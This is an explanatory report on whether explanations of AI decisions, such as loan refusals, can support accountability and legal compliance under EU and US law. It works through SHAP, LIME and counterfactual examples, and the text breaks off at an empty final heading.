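# Explanations of AI decisions as a basis for accountability, audit and regulatory compliance

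## What explanations of AI decisions are, and what accountability asks of them

An explanation of an AI decision is an account, given to a particular person, of how or why an AI system produced a particular output. Laws, auditors and companies increasingly treat such accounts as evidence about the decision. People want that evidence for different reasons.

Suppose a bank refuses a loan after an AI system scores the application and a loan officer looks at the score. The applicant wants to know what counted against her, whether any of it was wrong, and whether she would do better next year. Before the decision, the loan officer needed a way to tell whether the score fitted the application. The bank's auditor cares less about this refusal than about whether the system follows the bank's lending policy across thousands of files. A regulator asks whether the bank broke credit or discrimination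 law. If the applicant sues, a court will ask what the bank's grounds were when it refused her, and whether the law allows them.

These audiences also differ in what they already know. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, sort them into four groups (XAI is short for explainable AI):

| Group in Dhar and colleagues | In the loan case | Knowledge of the field | Technical knowledge | What the explanation is for |
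|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | The engineers who built the system | Low | High | Finding and fixing faults in the model |
| Operators | The loan officer | High | Low | Using the output in a decision |
| Validators | The auditor, the regulator | Medium | Medium | Checking fairness, robustness and compliance |
| Subjects | The applicant | Low | Low | Understanding, trusting or contesting the decision |

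Judges have no row of their own. They resemble validators, except that a judge can set the decision aside.

### How the output arose, and whether the decision was right

A model is a calculation, usually fitted to past cases by a computer, that takes in facts about a new case and returns an output such as a score. These facts are called input features, and can include income, years at the current address and missed payments.

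Some models, called interpretable models, are simple enough that the calculation itself explains the decision. Suppose a bank's scorecard starts every applicant at 500 points, adds 2 for each thousand dollars of income and subtracts 40 for each missed payment, and the bank refuses anyone who scores below 560. An applicant who earns $50,000 and has missed two payments scores 500 + 100 − 80 = 520, so the bank refuses her. Anyone with the scorecard can redo the sum and see that she would have got the loan if she had missed one fewer payment.

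A model that combines hundreds of features through thousands of branching rules cannot be read this way, and engineers call it a black box. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) also applies the term to models that their owners keep secret. Secrecy is a different obstacle, since the bank could withhold even the scorecard from the applicant. Complex models are usually given a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after the decision, often by changing the inputs and observing the output. It may be a feature attribution (a number for how much each input contributed) or a counterfactual explanation (a change to the inputs that would have produced a different decision).

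A post-hoc explanation is produced separately from the decision it explains, so it may not match how the model made that decision. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches the process that produced the decision. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) gives a version of faithfulness that an examiner can test. The model takes the applicant's data *x* and returns a prediction *ŷ*. The explanation is a second, readable rule that takes the same *x* and returns its own prediction *ỹ*. It is locally faithful if *ỹ* equals *ŷ* for this applicant and still does under small changes to *x*. An examiner can then measure how often the two predictions agree and identify the cases where they differ. Agreement is only limited evidence that the rule matches the model's process, because two quite different calculations can give the same answer on every case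 tested.

An explanation can be faithful without justifying the decision, that is, without giving reasons that show the decision to be right or lawful. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, count an explanation of a biased model as faithful if it correctly shows the bias. A letter stating truthfully that an applicant's ethnic origin lowered her score would faithfully explain an unlawful refusal but would not justify it. Conversely, a bank may be right to turn down an applicant who cannot repay and still send her a letter that misstates how its model reached the decision.

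*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) objects that post-hoc methods show which features influenced a prediction but not whether the reasoning is defensible by any explicit standard. That standard has to come from outside the model, from a source such as a credit statute or a bank's lending policy, and a person has to apply it.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, use "justification" more broadly, to mean defending the use of a model at all on the whole population it scores. In their account, developers and the deciding authority must show that the model is reliable, whereas a person who contests a single decision has to find the error herself. So a bank that meets a demand for justification by explaining only the one refusal shifts the burden from itself to the applicant.

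### Accountability as a relation

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. People often use "accountability" as a general word for good conduct, but Bovens wanted a definition narrow enough to check.

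In the loan case the actor is the bank, which chose the model, set the threshold and sent the letter. The model cannot be the actor because it cannot bear consequences. The forum might be a regulator, a court or an ombudsman. An explanation of the model's output meets part of one element in this relation, the duty to explain and justify, and it mostly explains rather than justifies. It also gives the forum material for questions, but someone at the bank has to answer them. Even a faithful explanation creates neither the obligation to give one nor the power to penalise a bad one.

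Bovens treats that last power as essential because the possibility of consequences, even if the forum never imposes any, separates being held to account from merely providing information. He interprets "consequences" broadly, since an ombudsman often cannot impose a penalty but can expose a failure that others then punish. He also denies that transparency amounts to accountability, because publishing something does not oblige any particular body to scrutinise it.

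The law most often directs an explanation to the applicant, but she is seldom a forum in Bovens's sense, because she can question the bank but cannot impose consequences on it for a poor answer. Her letter becomes part of holding the bank accountable when she takes it to someone who has that power.

In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that explanations of a model's workings leave out the choices people made in designing and deploying it, and that the public needs a justification of the whole system in terms it can argue with. She describes the "Catch and Revoke" policy that the US State Department announced in March 2025, under which an AI tool reviewed foreign students' social media posts for signs of support for terrorist groups. News reports counted 1,400 visa revocations in the first month and a half. The government at first cited a 1952 immigration statute, and later only a criminal-records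 check, but did not explain how its officials were using the tool. On her argument, telling each student which phrases had counted against them would not have fixed this. She is right that such an explanation leaves out the choices behind the system, but a student whom the tool had confused with someone else would first need an explanation of their own case. A justification of the whole system therefore seems to supplement individual explanations rather than replace them.

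### How explanation became a legal demand

Explanation methods have mostly served the engineers who build models. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports a 2020 survey by Bhatt and colleagues, which found that organisations often used explanations only for internal troubleshooting and did not show them to users. Much interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, is still aimed mainly at developers. By 2020, however, legal scholars had been arguing for several years about whether European law entitled ordinary people to an explanation.

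The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016, to take effect in 2018. In *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, Goodman and Flaxman (2016) wrote that the regulation would in effect create such a right. They held that an adequate explanation would, at a minimum, relate input features to predictions, so that people could ask whether the model was less likely to recommend a loan for a member of a minority, or which features played the largest role.

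Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017) that explanations of how a system works had been confused with explanations of individual decisions. A lender can describe how its scoring system works before anyone applies, but it can explain an applicant's score only afterwards. The GDPR's phrase "an explanation of the decision reached" appears in Recital 71, part of the non-binding preamble. The binding safeguards in Article 22 are human intervention, a chance to state one's view and a right to contest the decision. Legislators had apparently dropped explanation from the binding text on purpose, after an earlier draft had included it. Wachter and colleagues concluded that only a limited "right to be informed" about the system remained.

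Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, argued that Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR amount to a right to explanation, whatever one calls it, because they promise "meaningful information about the logic involved". In their view, this information must at least be enough for people to exercise their other rights. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) found the combination of articles and recital too unclear to settle whether such a right exists, and expected countries to interpret it differently. The main question was whether "the logic involved" meant the logic of the system or of the individual decision. The EU's later AI Act has a binding article on explaining certain individual decisions.

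Doshi-Velez and colleagues asked what explanations the law already demands of human decision-makers and whether a machine could supply them. They found that a legally useful explanation answers at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently. The situations in which an explanation is required vary much more. For example, an American judge must give reasons for a criminal sentence, but a jury need not explain its decision. People generally expect an explanation when the decision affected someone other than the decision-maker, knowing about an error would be useful, and there is reason to suspect an error.

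An explanation of an AI decision need not describe the model's internal workings, just as a person can explain a decision without describing their neurons. The working group concluded that AI systems could and should, for the present, meet a standard of explanation similar to the one for humans. To find out whether race affected a loan decision, for example, an examiner can resubmit the application with only the race changed. The working group points out that this test doesn't work when a model never receives race as an input but reconstructs it from other data, such as shopping patterns, because there is then no single entry to change.

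Two alternatives to explanation are outcome tests and mathematical guarantees that the system followed its rules. An outcome test, such as a comparison of approval rates between men and women with other factors held equal, can reveal discrimination that no single file would show, but it cannot be used to assign blame for a single decision.

In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) worked out what such a guarantee could look like. They criticized the common demand that agencies publish their source code. A machine-learning system's code, they argued, shows how the system learns but not the rule it learned from its data. Publishing the code would also help tax evaders game an audit rule, and people still wouldn't know whether the published rule was the one applied to them. In the US State Department's visa lottery, an official could rerun a fully public program until it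 picked the names the official preferred.

Kroll and colleagues' alternative is procedural regularity, which means proving that the authority applied the same announced rule in every case. The authority fixes the rule before it knows who the subjects will be and publishes a cryptographic commitment to it, which prevents later changes without revealing the rule. Afterwards it proves, still without revealing the rule, that each result follows from that rule and the person's data, and that no interested party controlled any random draw. They say this does not make the rule a good one. An applicant refused by a bank would learn that it had applied the same rule to her as to everyone else, but perhaps nothing about why it refused her.

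In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that trying to explain black boxes is likely to prolong bad practice, and urged designers to build interpretable models instead. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning*, she also proposed that deployers be allowed to use a black box in a high-stakes decision only after proving that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists.

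### Four questions for an explanation that others rely on

The language used to describe explanations has since become more ambitious. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) calls explanations legal instruments and argues for an infrastructure that would make them legally verifiable. An explanation works as governance infrastructure when an auditor, a regulator or a court can base its own decision on it. Whether it can be used this way depends on the answers to four questions.

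1. Did the decision-maker fix the account when it made the decision? American courts review a public agency's action on the grounds the agency gave at the time, and Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, gives the reason this matters for records in general: a reader cannot tell an accurate later account from a rationalisation. Post-hoc explanations come later by definition. That need not be fatal if the bank kept the inputs and the exact version of the model, since an examiner can then run the case again, but AI systems do not keep such things unless someone designs them to.

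2. Does the account match how the decision came about? This is faithfulness, applied to the whole decision. If the loan officer overruled the score, a perfect explanation of the score explains the wrong thing.

3. Can someone who distrusts its maker check it? The bank writes the explanation and has an interest in how the applicant takes it. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) notes that a decision-maker could shape an explanation so as to make a challenge less likely. For auditors, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) states the requirement simply: two of them should reach the same conclusion.

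4. Can its recipient act on it? The applicant may want to correct an error, contest the refusal or qualify next time, and these call for different information. Knowing that another $5,000 of income would have secured the loan helps her plan. It does not tell her that the bank had recorded her present income wrongly.

An explanation can do well on some of these and badly on others. Kroll and colleagues' sealed rule is strong on timing and on checking by a distrustful outsider, but it gives the applicant almost nothing to act on. She can act on a short letter that gives low income as the reason, but she has only the bank's word that it is true.

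## The legal right of affected people to an explanation

The refused loan applicant's right to demand more than a short letter depends on where she lives and how much of the decision the software made. In the European Union, the GDPR, the AI Act and a new directive on consumer credit give her overlapping rights. In the United States, lenders have had to give applicants reasons since the 1970s, whatever method they used to decide. These laws differ on what triggers the duty to explain, who must explain, what they must tell her and what they may withhold.

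### The GDPR and "solely automated" decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An example in the preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if a statute authorises it. Article 22 requires safeguards, such as the right to contest the decision, when the automation is based on a contract or consent. A statute that authorises automation must include its own safeguards.

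The right to information is in a different article, Article 15(1)(h), which lets people ask a controller (the party that decides why and how to use their personal data) whether it makes such decisions about them. If it does, it must give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and tell them the significance and expected consequences of the processing. It normally has a month to answer.

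Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so banks seemed able to avoid it by placing a loan officer between the score and the refusal. In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for Austria's social affairs ministry, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) write that lawyers had long agreed that token human involvement was not enough, and that the officer needed the training and authority to depart from the software's proposal. But they also describe a widespread view that Article 22 ceased to apply once someone was in a position to review each case, even if that person habitually deferred to the software.

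The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. The agency gave her the score and a general outline of its method but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret, and it argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it in deciding whether to make, perform or end a contract. Otherwise, the duty to explain would fall only on the bank, which could not meet it because the agency held the necessary information.

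The ruling places the duty on the party that holds the model. It also makes the duty depend on how lenders use a score in practice, which applicants can rarely see.

### What the explanation must contain

The leading case on what an explanation must contain began with a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. An Austrian operator refused the contract to a customer, known as CK in the case, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her insufficiently creditworthy. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic involved. The agency challenged the order in court, claiming trade secrecy, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK only her score and that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. The score suggested very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal. The City of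 Vienna nevertheless declined to enforce the court's judgment because it considered that the agency had told her enough. CK sued, and a Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the agency still had to tell her.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of the result it produced. The ruling largely settles the 2017 dispute in favour of Selbst and Powles and against Wachter and colleagues. The judges relied on the preamble's mention of an explanation to interpret the phrase about the logic involved, although the preamble is not binding. They reasoned that a person who does not understand why a decision went against her cannot effectively contest it.

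The controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in concise and plain language, so that she can understand which of her data it used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand how the controller used them. The controller has this duty even if the model is complex. Providing a mathematical formula or describing every step of the calculation does not meet the duty, because neither is concise and intelligible.

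The word "actually" makes faithfulness a legal requirement. An agency breaches Article 15 if it describes a calculation it did not use, however clear the description is. In CK's case, the Court held that the agency must explain the procedure behind the assessment that actually led to the refusal, including why that assessment differed from the favourable result she had received.

She may still be unable to tell whether the new account is true. The Vienna court had appointed an expert to determine what information she would need to check it. His list included her data, the formula, the value the agency assigned her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. He also wanted scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court feared that without such material a controller could give false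 information unnoticed. The Court of Justice did not adopt the list. It confirmed that people can check whether the data about them are correct, but it did not say that they must receive enough information to recompute the result. They depend on an authority or a court to do that, because it can demand more information than they can.

The Court also suggested that, for profiling like this, a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Such a counterfactual explanation, for example that one fewer missed payment would have secured the loan, is short enough for anyone to follow. But it alone would not show her what else the bank had considered, such as her address. A cautious controller would therefore also list the data it used, which the Court requires in any case.

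Under the Court's ruling, a controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed material to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see. An Austrian statute denied access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR rules out such a provision because a member state cannot decide the outcome of that weighing in advance.

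Few people would pursue a dispute over a €10 contract as far as CK did. Her victory came more than five years after an Austrian court had first ruled in her favour, and the case then went back to Vienna for a further decision.

The text on which both judgments rest may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of situations in which companies may fully automate a decision. A company could then treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken the decision. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint critique by digital rights groups, treated the data protection changes as still pending in June 2026. The omnibus regulation that the EU adopted in July 2026 amends the AI Act and the rules on aviation and machinery but does not change the GDPR.

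### The AI Act and decisions "on the basis of" an output

Article 86 of the AI Act is aimed at decisions in which a human decision-maker plays a real part. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The list covers systems for scoring credit, hiring and managing workers, admitting and grading students, granting public benefits and pricing life and health insurance, as well as uses in policing, migration and the courts. It leaves out software that detects financial fraud, and Article 86 exempts the safety components of critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, who must consider them harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person does not have to prove the harm before asking for an explanation.

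The deployer must provide the explanation, so in the loan case the duty falls on the bank, not the firm that built the model. The bank must give clear and meaningful explanations of the role the system played in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. It might have to say that its officer treated the score as one of three considerations and refused mainly because of unstable income. The wording does not clearly require the bank to say how the model arrived at the score. When a person and a machine share a decision, this kind of account is closer to what happened than a detailed explanation of the score would be.

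The preamble refers to decisions based "mainly" on the AI system's output, which would exclude those of an officer who treats the score as one factor among several. Wendehorst and Dorffner read Article 86 more broadly, as covering any use of an output that is by its nature capable of materially influencing the result. They concede that the SCHUFA judgment removed much of the need for a separate right, but argue that legislators cannot have meant to enact a provision that adds nothing to GDPR Article 22. Their reading fits the article's purpose better, though a bank could reasonably cite the preamble against it.

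A provider can also remove a system from the scope of the right to an explanation. Article 6(3) of the Act exempts systems in the listed areas that do not materially influence decisions, and the provider makes that assessment itself. Wendehorst and Dorffner conclude that Article 86 does not cover an exempted system. They add that a bank using a system that remains high-risk cannot avoid the duty to explain by claiming that the output played only a minor role, since any deployer could then avoid the duty at will. Providers must still register the systems they exempt, but EDRi objects that, since the 2026 amendments, the public entry no longer has to include the provider's reasons for the exemption. An applicant who suspects a wrong classification will therefore have little evidence of it.

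Article 86 has no trade secret clause, but it is subject to exceptions in EU law and in national law that complies with EU law. It also applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right. Someone who gets no answer can complain to a market surveillance authority, the body that polices products under the Act. Wendehorst and Dorffner doubt that such a complaint should count as a legal remedy.

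### Consumer credit and processing that is merely "involved"

Since 20 November 2026, a more specific rule has applied to most consumer loans up to €100,000, but not to mortgages. The rule is Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, which takes effect through each member state's own legislation. It applies whenever a consumer's creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. The processing does not have to be decisive or use AI, so a computer that adds up a scorecard is enough.

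On request, the creditor must give the consumer a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, even if it bought the score from an agency. The explanation must include the logic and risks of the automated processing, and its significance and effects on the decision. The consumer can also state her point of view and ask the creditor to review both the assessment and the decision. If the creditor refuses the loan, it must tell her that it used automated processing and how to contest the result. Article 18(8) contains no exemption for trade secrets. A creditor that claims trade secrecy will probably face the procedure from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, since the same personal data are involved.

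The three triggers give different answers when the bank's loan officer has a larger or smaller part in the decision:

| How the bank reached its refusal | GDPR: "solely" automated | AI Act: "on the basis of" an output | Credit directive: processing "involved" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software refuses and nobody looks at the file | Yes | Yes, where other EU law leaves a gap | Yes |
| An officer signs every refusal the score recommends | Yes, if the officer adds no real judgement | Yes, where other EU law leaves a gap | Yes |
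| An officer weighs the score against the rest of the file | Only if the officer draws strongly on the score | Probably, though "mainly" in the preamble leaves doubt | Yes |
| The score is good, but the officer refuses on other grounds | No | Doubtful | Yes |

A consumer applying for a loan will therefore usually do best under the directive. Article 86 will add little for her, because it applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation. It matters more to a rejected job applicant or a person who loses a benefit, when a manager or an official used a score but genuinely made the decision.

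### When the AI Act's right takes effect

The AI Act was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, which postponed the central duties. The official reasons were that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities.

| Date | What begins to apply |
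|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Act in general, except for provisions with a date of their own |
| 2 December 2027 | Classification rules, requirements and operators' duties for Annex III systems, such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | The same rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

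The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so by default it has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the omnibus did not change this date, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a client briefing, also treats it as the start date for every remaining provision that legislators did not postpone.

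The right probably does not cover any system yet. Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and Article 6(2), the rule that makes an Annex III system high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. Even if Article 86 can apply without Article 6, because it refers to the Annex III list directly, the amended Article 111(2) creates a further obstacle. It says that the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed rules take effect only if the design of those systems changes significantly after that date. "Operators" includes deployers, and every system in use today was on the market before December 2027. Together, these provisions make 2 December 2027 the first date on which a person could rely on Article 86 with any confidence. A court could still decide that the right applies earlier, because the recital on the exemption for older systems is mostly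 about providers and their certification duties, not about explaining decisions to the people they affect.

The wait could be much longer for older systems. A bank that keeps using an unaltered scoring model from 2026 may never owe an explanation under Article 86, whereas a public authority must comply by August 2030 even if its system is unaltered. EDRi warns that this gives providers a reason to bring systems to market before the deadline. The official reasons for the delay also fit Article 86 poorly. A provider may need a technical standard to test a model for robustness, but a bank does not need one to tell an applicant what part a score played. The deployer's duty under Article 26(11) to tell people that it is using a high-risk system is also postponed, so in the meantime people may not know that there is anything to ask about.

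### The American duty to give principal reasons

American credit law gives applicants a right to an explanation regardless of how automated the decision was. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, the right arises when a creditor takes "adverse action", such as refusing an application. The creditor must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and must either state its reasons or tell her that she can ask for them.

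The lender must give specific reasons, and they must be the principal ones. It may not simply write that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. According to the regulation's official commentary, the lender must give factors it actually considered or scored, and may not leave out a principal reason even if the applicant would be puzzled by its connection with creditworthiness. There is no exception for trade secrets. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

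The commentary allows more than one method of picking the principal reasons out of a score. The lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who just passed, or with the average among all applicants, and report the factors on which she falls furthest short. Suppose the applicant earned 100 points for income and lost 80 for two missed payments. If applicants who just passed averaged 110 points for income and lost 40 for missed payments, she is 10 points short on income and 40 short on payments, so missed payments come first. If all applicants averaged 140 for income and lost 60 for missed payments, she is 40 short on income and 20 short on payments, so income comes first. A letter based on either comparison would be lawful. With two factors, the letter can list both, but with hundreds of factors and room for four, the choice of comparison can determine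 which reasons she sees.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it stated that a creditor may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding its own model is no defence. It added that creditors who rely on post-hoc explanations must be able to validate them, which may be impossible for some models. In 2023 it warned creditors against simply choosing the closest reason on its sample form. For example, a creditor that cut someone's credit because of where she shopped could not just write "purchasing history".

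The circulars' current weight is uncertain because the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025 and has retreated from many of its earlier positions. But lenders' duty does not depend on the circulars, since Regulation B itself requires specific principal reasons. Applicants can also sue under the Act without waiting for a regulator.

### Colorado and California

Outside credit, American duties to explain automated decisions come mostly from state law. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that would have required companies to tell people the reasons for an adverse decision and how much AI contributed to it. The law never took effect. The AI company xAI sued, and a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026, as Scace reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). Less than three weeks later, the governor signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's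 *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). It will apply to decisions from 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

The new trigger is an automated output that "materially influences" a decision about education, work, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. This test is close to Wendehorst and Dorffner's broad reading of Article 86 and would cover decisions in which an officer weighs a score against the rest of the file.

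The deployer must give notice that it uses such technology. Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, it must describe in plain language the decision and the technology's role in it, and tell the person how to find out the system's name, version and developer and the kinds and sources of personal data it used. The person can correct inaccurate data, but not a score or prediction, and can ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

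The text no longer expressly requires reasons. It mentions the "principal factors" behind an output only among the things that a human reviewer must be able to find out, and it does not expressly give the applicant a right to them. The attorney general must adopt rules on the content of the notices by 1 January 2027 and could ask for more detail. A lender can use its federal credit notice to comply with the Colorado law as well, if that notice also contains what Colorado requires, so a refused borrower in Colorado will still learn more than a refused tenant.

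Colorado also largely lets companies decide what to keep secret. A deployer may withhold trade secrets from a consumer if it discloses that it is withholding something, and a developer may withhold them from a deployer on the same condition. Neither has to show the material to a court or an authority first, whereas the EU's judges require companies to do so. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* notes that the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a curable violation.

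California's rules resemble the GDPR more closely, although DLA Piper (2026) describes them as the closest state counterpart to Colorado's. The state's privacy regulator adopted them in 2025 under the California Consumer Privacy Act, and businesses that already use automated decision technology must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in a significant decision, such as one about a job, a home or a loan. A business falls outside them if a person who understands the output reviews it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

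If a consumer asks, the business must explain the technology's logic well enough for her to understand how it processed her information. The business must also tell her what it decided and how it used the technology's output to make that decision. It may withhold trade secrets. These rules entitle her to more information than Colorado's notice does, but the Act exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already governs, which includes much of what a bank collects from someone applying for a personal loan. A Californian who is refused a loan will therefore usually have to rely on the principal reasons in her federal notice.

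## How feature attributions and counterfactuals are computed, and what they show

A lender that scores applicants with a black-box model still has to find reasons to put in its letters to them, or find a change that would have led to a different result. Engineers usually compute the reasons as feature attributions and the change as a counterfactual explanation. They can compute both for a model of any complexity, because they only need to run it on inputs they choose. But an attribution or a counterfactual can be exactly correct and still lead the applicant to a false conclusion, even when the model has only two inputs.

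### SHAP and LIME

Suppose a bank's model uses two facts about an applicant: whether she has a steady job (J) and whether she has savings (S). Each is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The score is

f = 0.2 + 0.3J + 0.1S + 0.3JS

and the bank approves anyone who scores at least 0.6. The final term is an interaction, which means that the effect of one input depends on the other. Savings add 0.1 to the score of someone without a steady job but 0.4 to the score of someone with one.

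| Steady job | Savings | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.2 | Refusal |
| No | Yes | 0.3 | Refusal |
| Yes | No | 0.5 | Refusal |
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 | Approval |

Half of all applicants have a steady job and, independently, half have savings, so the four combinations are equally common and the average score is 0.475. The applicant, who has a job but no savings, scores 0.5, and the bank refuses her.

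SHAP, the best-known feature attribution, divides the gap between her score and the average among her inputs. Lundberg and Lee introduced it in 2017, adapting a rule that Lloyd Shapley had proposed in 1953 for sharing the winnings of a game among players who cooperate. For any set T of inputs, let v(T) be the model's average output when the inputs in T keep her values and the others take the values of applicants drawn at random. With no input fixed, v is the overall average, 0.475. With her job fixed it is 0.7, the average of 0.5 and 0.9. With her lack of savings fixed it is 0.35, and with both fixed it is her own score, 0.5. In a model with d inputs, the SHAP value of input j is

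Φⱼ = Σ [ |T|! (d − |T| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(T ∪ {j}) − v(T) ]

where the sum runs over every set T that leaves out j, and |T| is the number of inputs in T. The difference v(T ∪ {j}) − v(T) is the shift in the average output when j joins the set. The factorials are weights that turn the sum into an average over every order in which the inputs could join. With two inputs there are two orders:

| Order | Contribution of the job | Contribution of savings |
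|---|---|---|
| Job, then savings | 0.7 − 0.475 = +0.225 | 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2 |
| Savings, then job | 0.5 − 0.35 = +0.15 | 0.35 − 0.475 = −0.125 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | +0.1875 | −0.1625 |

The two SHAP values add up to 0.025, the gap between her score and the average. The bank could truthfully write that, compared with the average applicant, her job helped her and her lack of savings hurt her. But she cannot tell from these numbers that saving would raise her score by 0.4, to 0.9. If she assumed that savings would only cancel the −0.1625 attributed to her lack of them, she would expect a score of about 0.66. If the bank's threshold were 0.7, she would wrongly conclude that saving would not get her over it.

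The number of sets doubles with each added input, so a model with 20 inputs has more than a million sets, and software often has to estimate the values. The values also depend on which group the bank chooses to average over. In the usual version of SHAP, the software draws the missing inputs without regard to the fixed ones, so it may run the model on a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job. Averaging only over people who share the applicant's fixed values avoids such cases, but those averages are harder to estimate from data.

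LIME is an older method from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, whose 2016 paper *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* makes the general case for explaining models without looking inside them. LIME creates altered copies of the applicant's data, runs the model on each, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. The slopes of that formula are the explanation. In the loan model, if only the closest copies count, the slope is 0.3 for the job and 0.4 for savings. If all four cases count equally, it is 0.45 for the job and 0.25 for savings. Whether her job or her savings looks more important therefore depends on how wide a neighbourhood of copies the bank has set.

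### Counterfactual explanations

*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) gives the standard definition of a counterfactual explanation as an optimisation problem: among all changes that make the model return the wanted decision, find the one with the lowest cost. In the loan model, that change is acquiring savings, which brings the applicant to 0.9 and an approval.

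Computing a counterfactual requires a measure for comparing changes to different inputs. A bank must decide how many dollars of income count as much as one missed payment, and it must rule out impossible changes, such as becoming younger. According to Artelt and colleagues, the right measure depends heavily on the use, but many toolkits default to a generic mathematical distance. The standard definition of a counterfactual also ignores cause and effect. It assumes that the applicant can change each input without affecting the others, although someone who works longer hours to save more may have to give up a course of study that the model also counts.

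Suppose the applicant follows the advice and builds up savings, but then loses her job. She now scores 0.3, lower than before, and the bank refuses her again, even though it has not changed the model. The explanation was true only for an applicant with both savings and a job.

Finding the nearest counterfactual is also hard for the models that most need explaining. Artelt and colleagues collected the known results, most of which concern yes/no inputs. A computer can quickly find the nearest counterfactual for a single decision tree (a flowchart of yes/no tests that ends in a decision). For common neural networks and ensembles of many trees, the problem is NP-hard, so no method is fast on every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. They also proved that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee even an approximate answer within an exponentially large factor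 of the best one when the goal combines a small change with the wanted output.

These are worst-case results, and Artelt and colleagues note that common heuristics often find useful counterfactuals anyway. Much less is known about inputs that vary continuously, such as income. But a bank that writes "you would have needed $10,000 more in savings" can seldom promise that no easier change would have worked.

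### What a recipient can infer from an explanation

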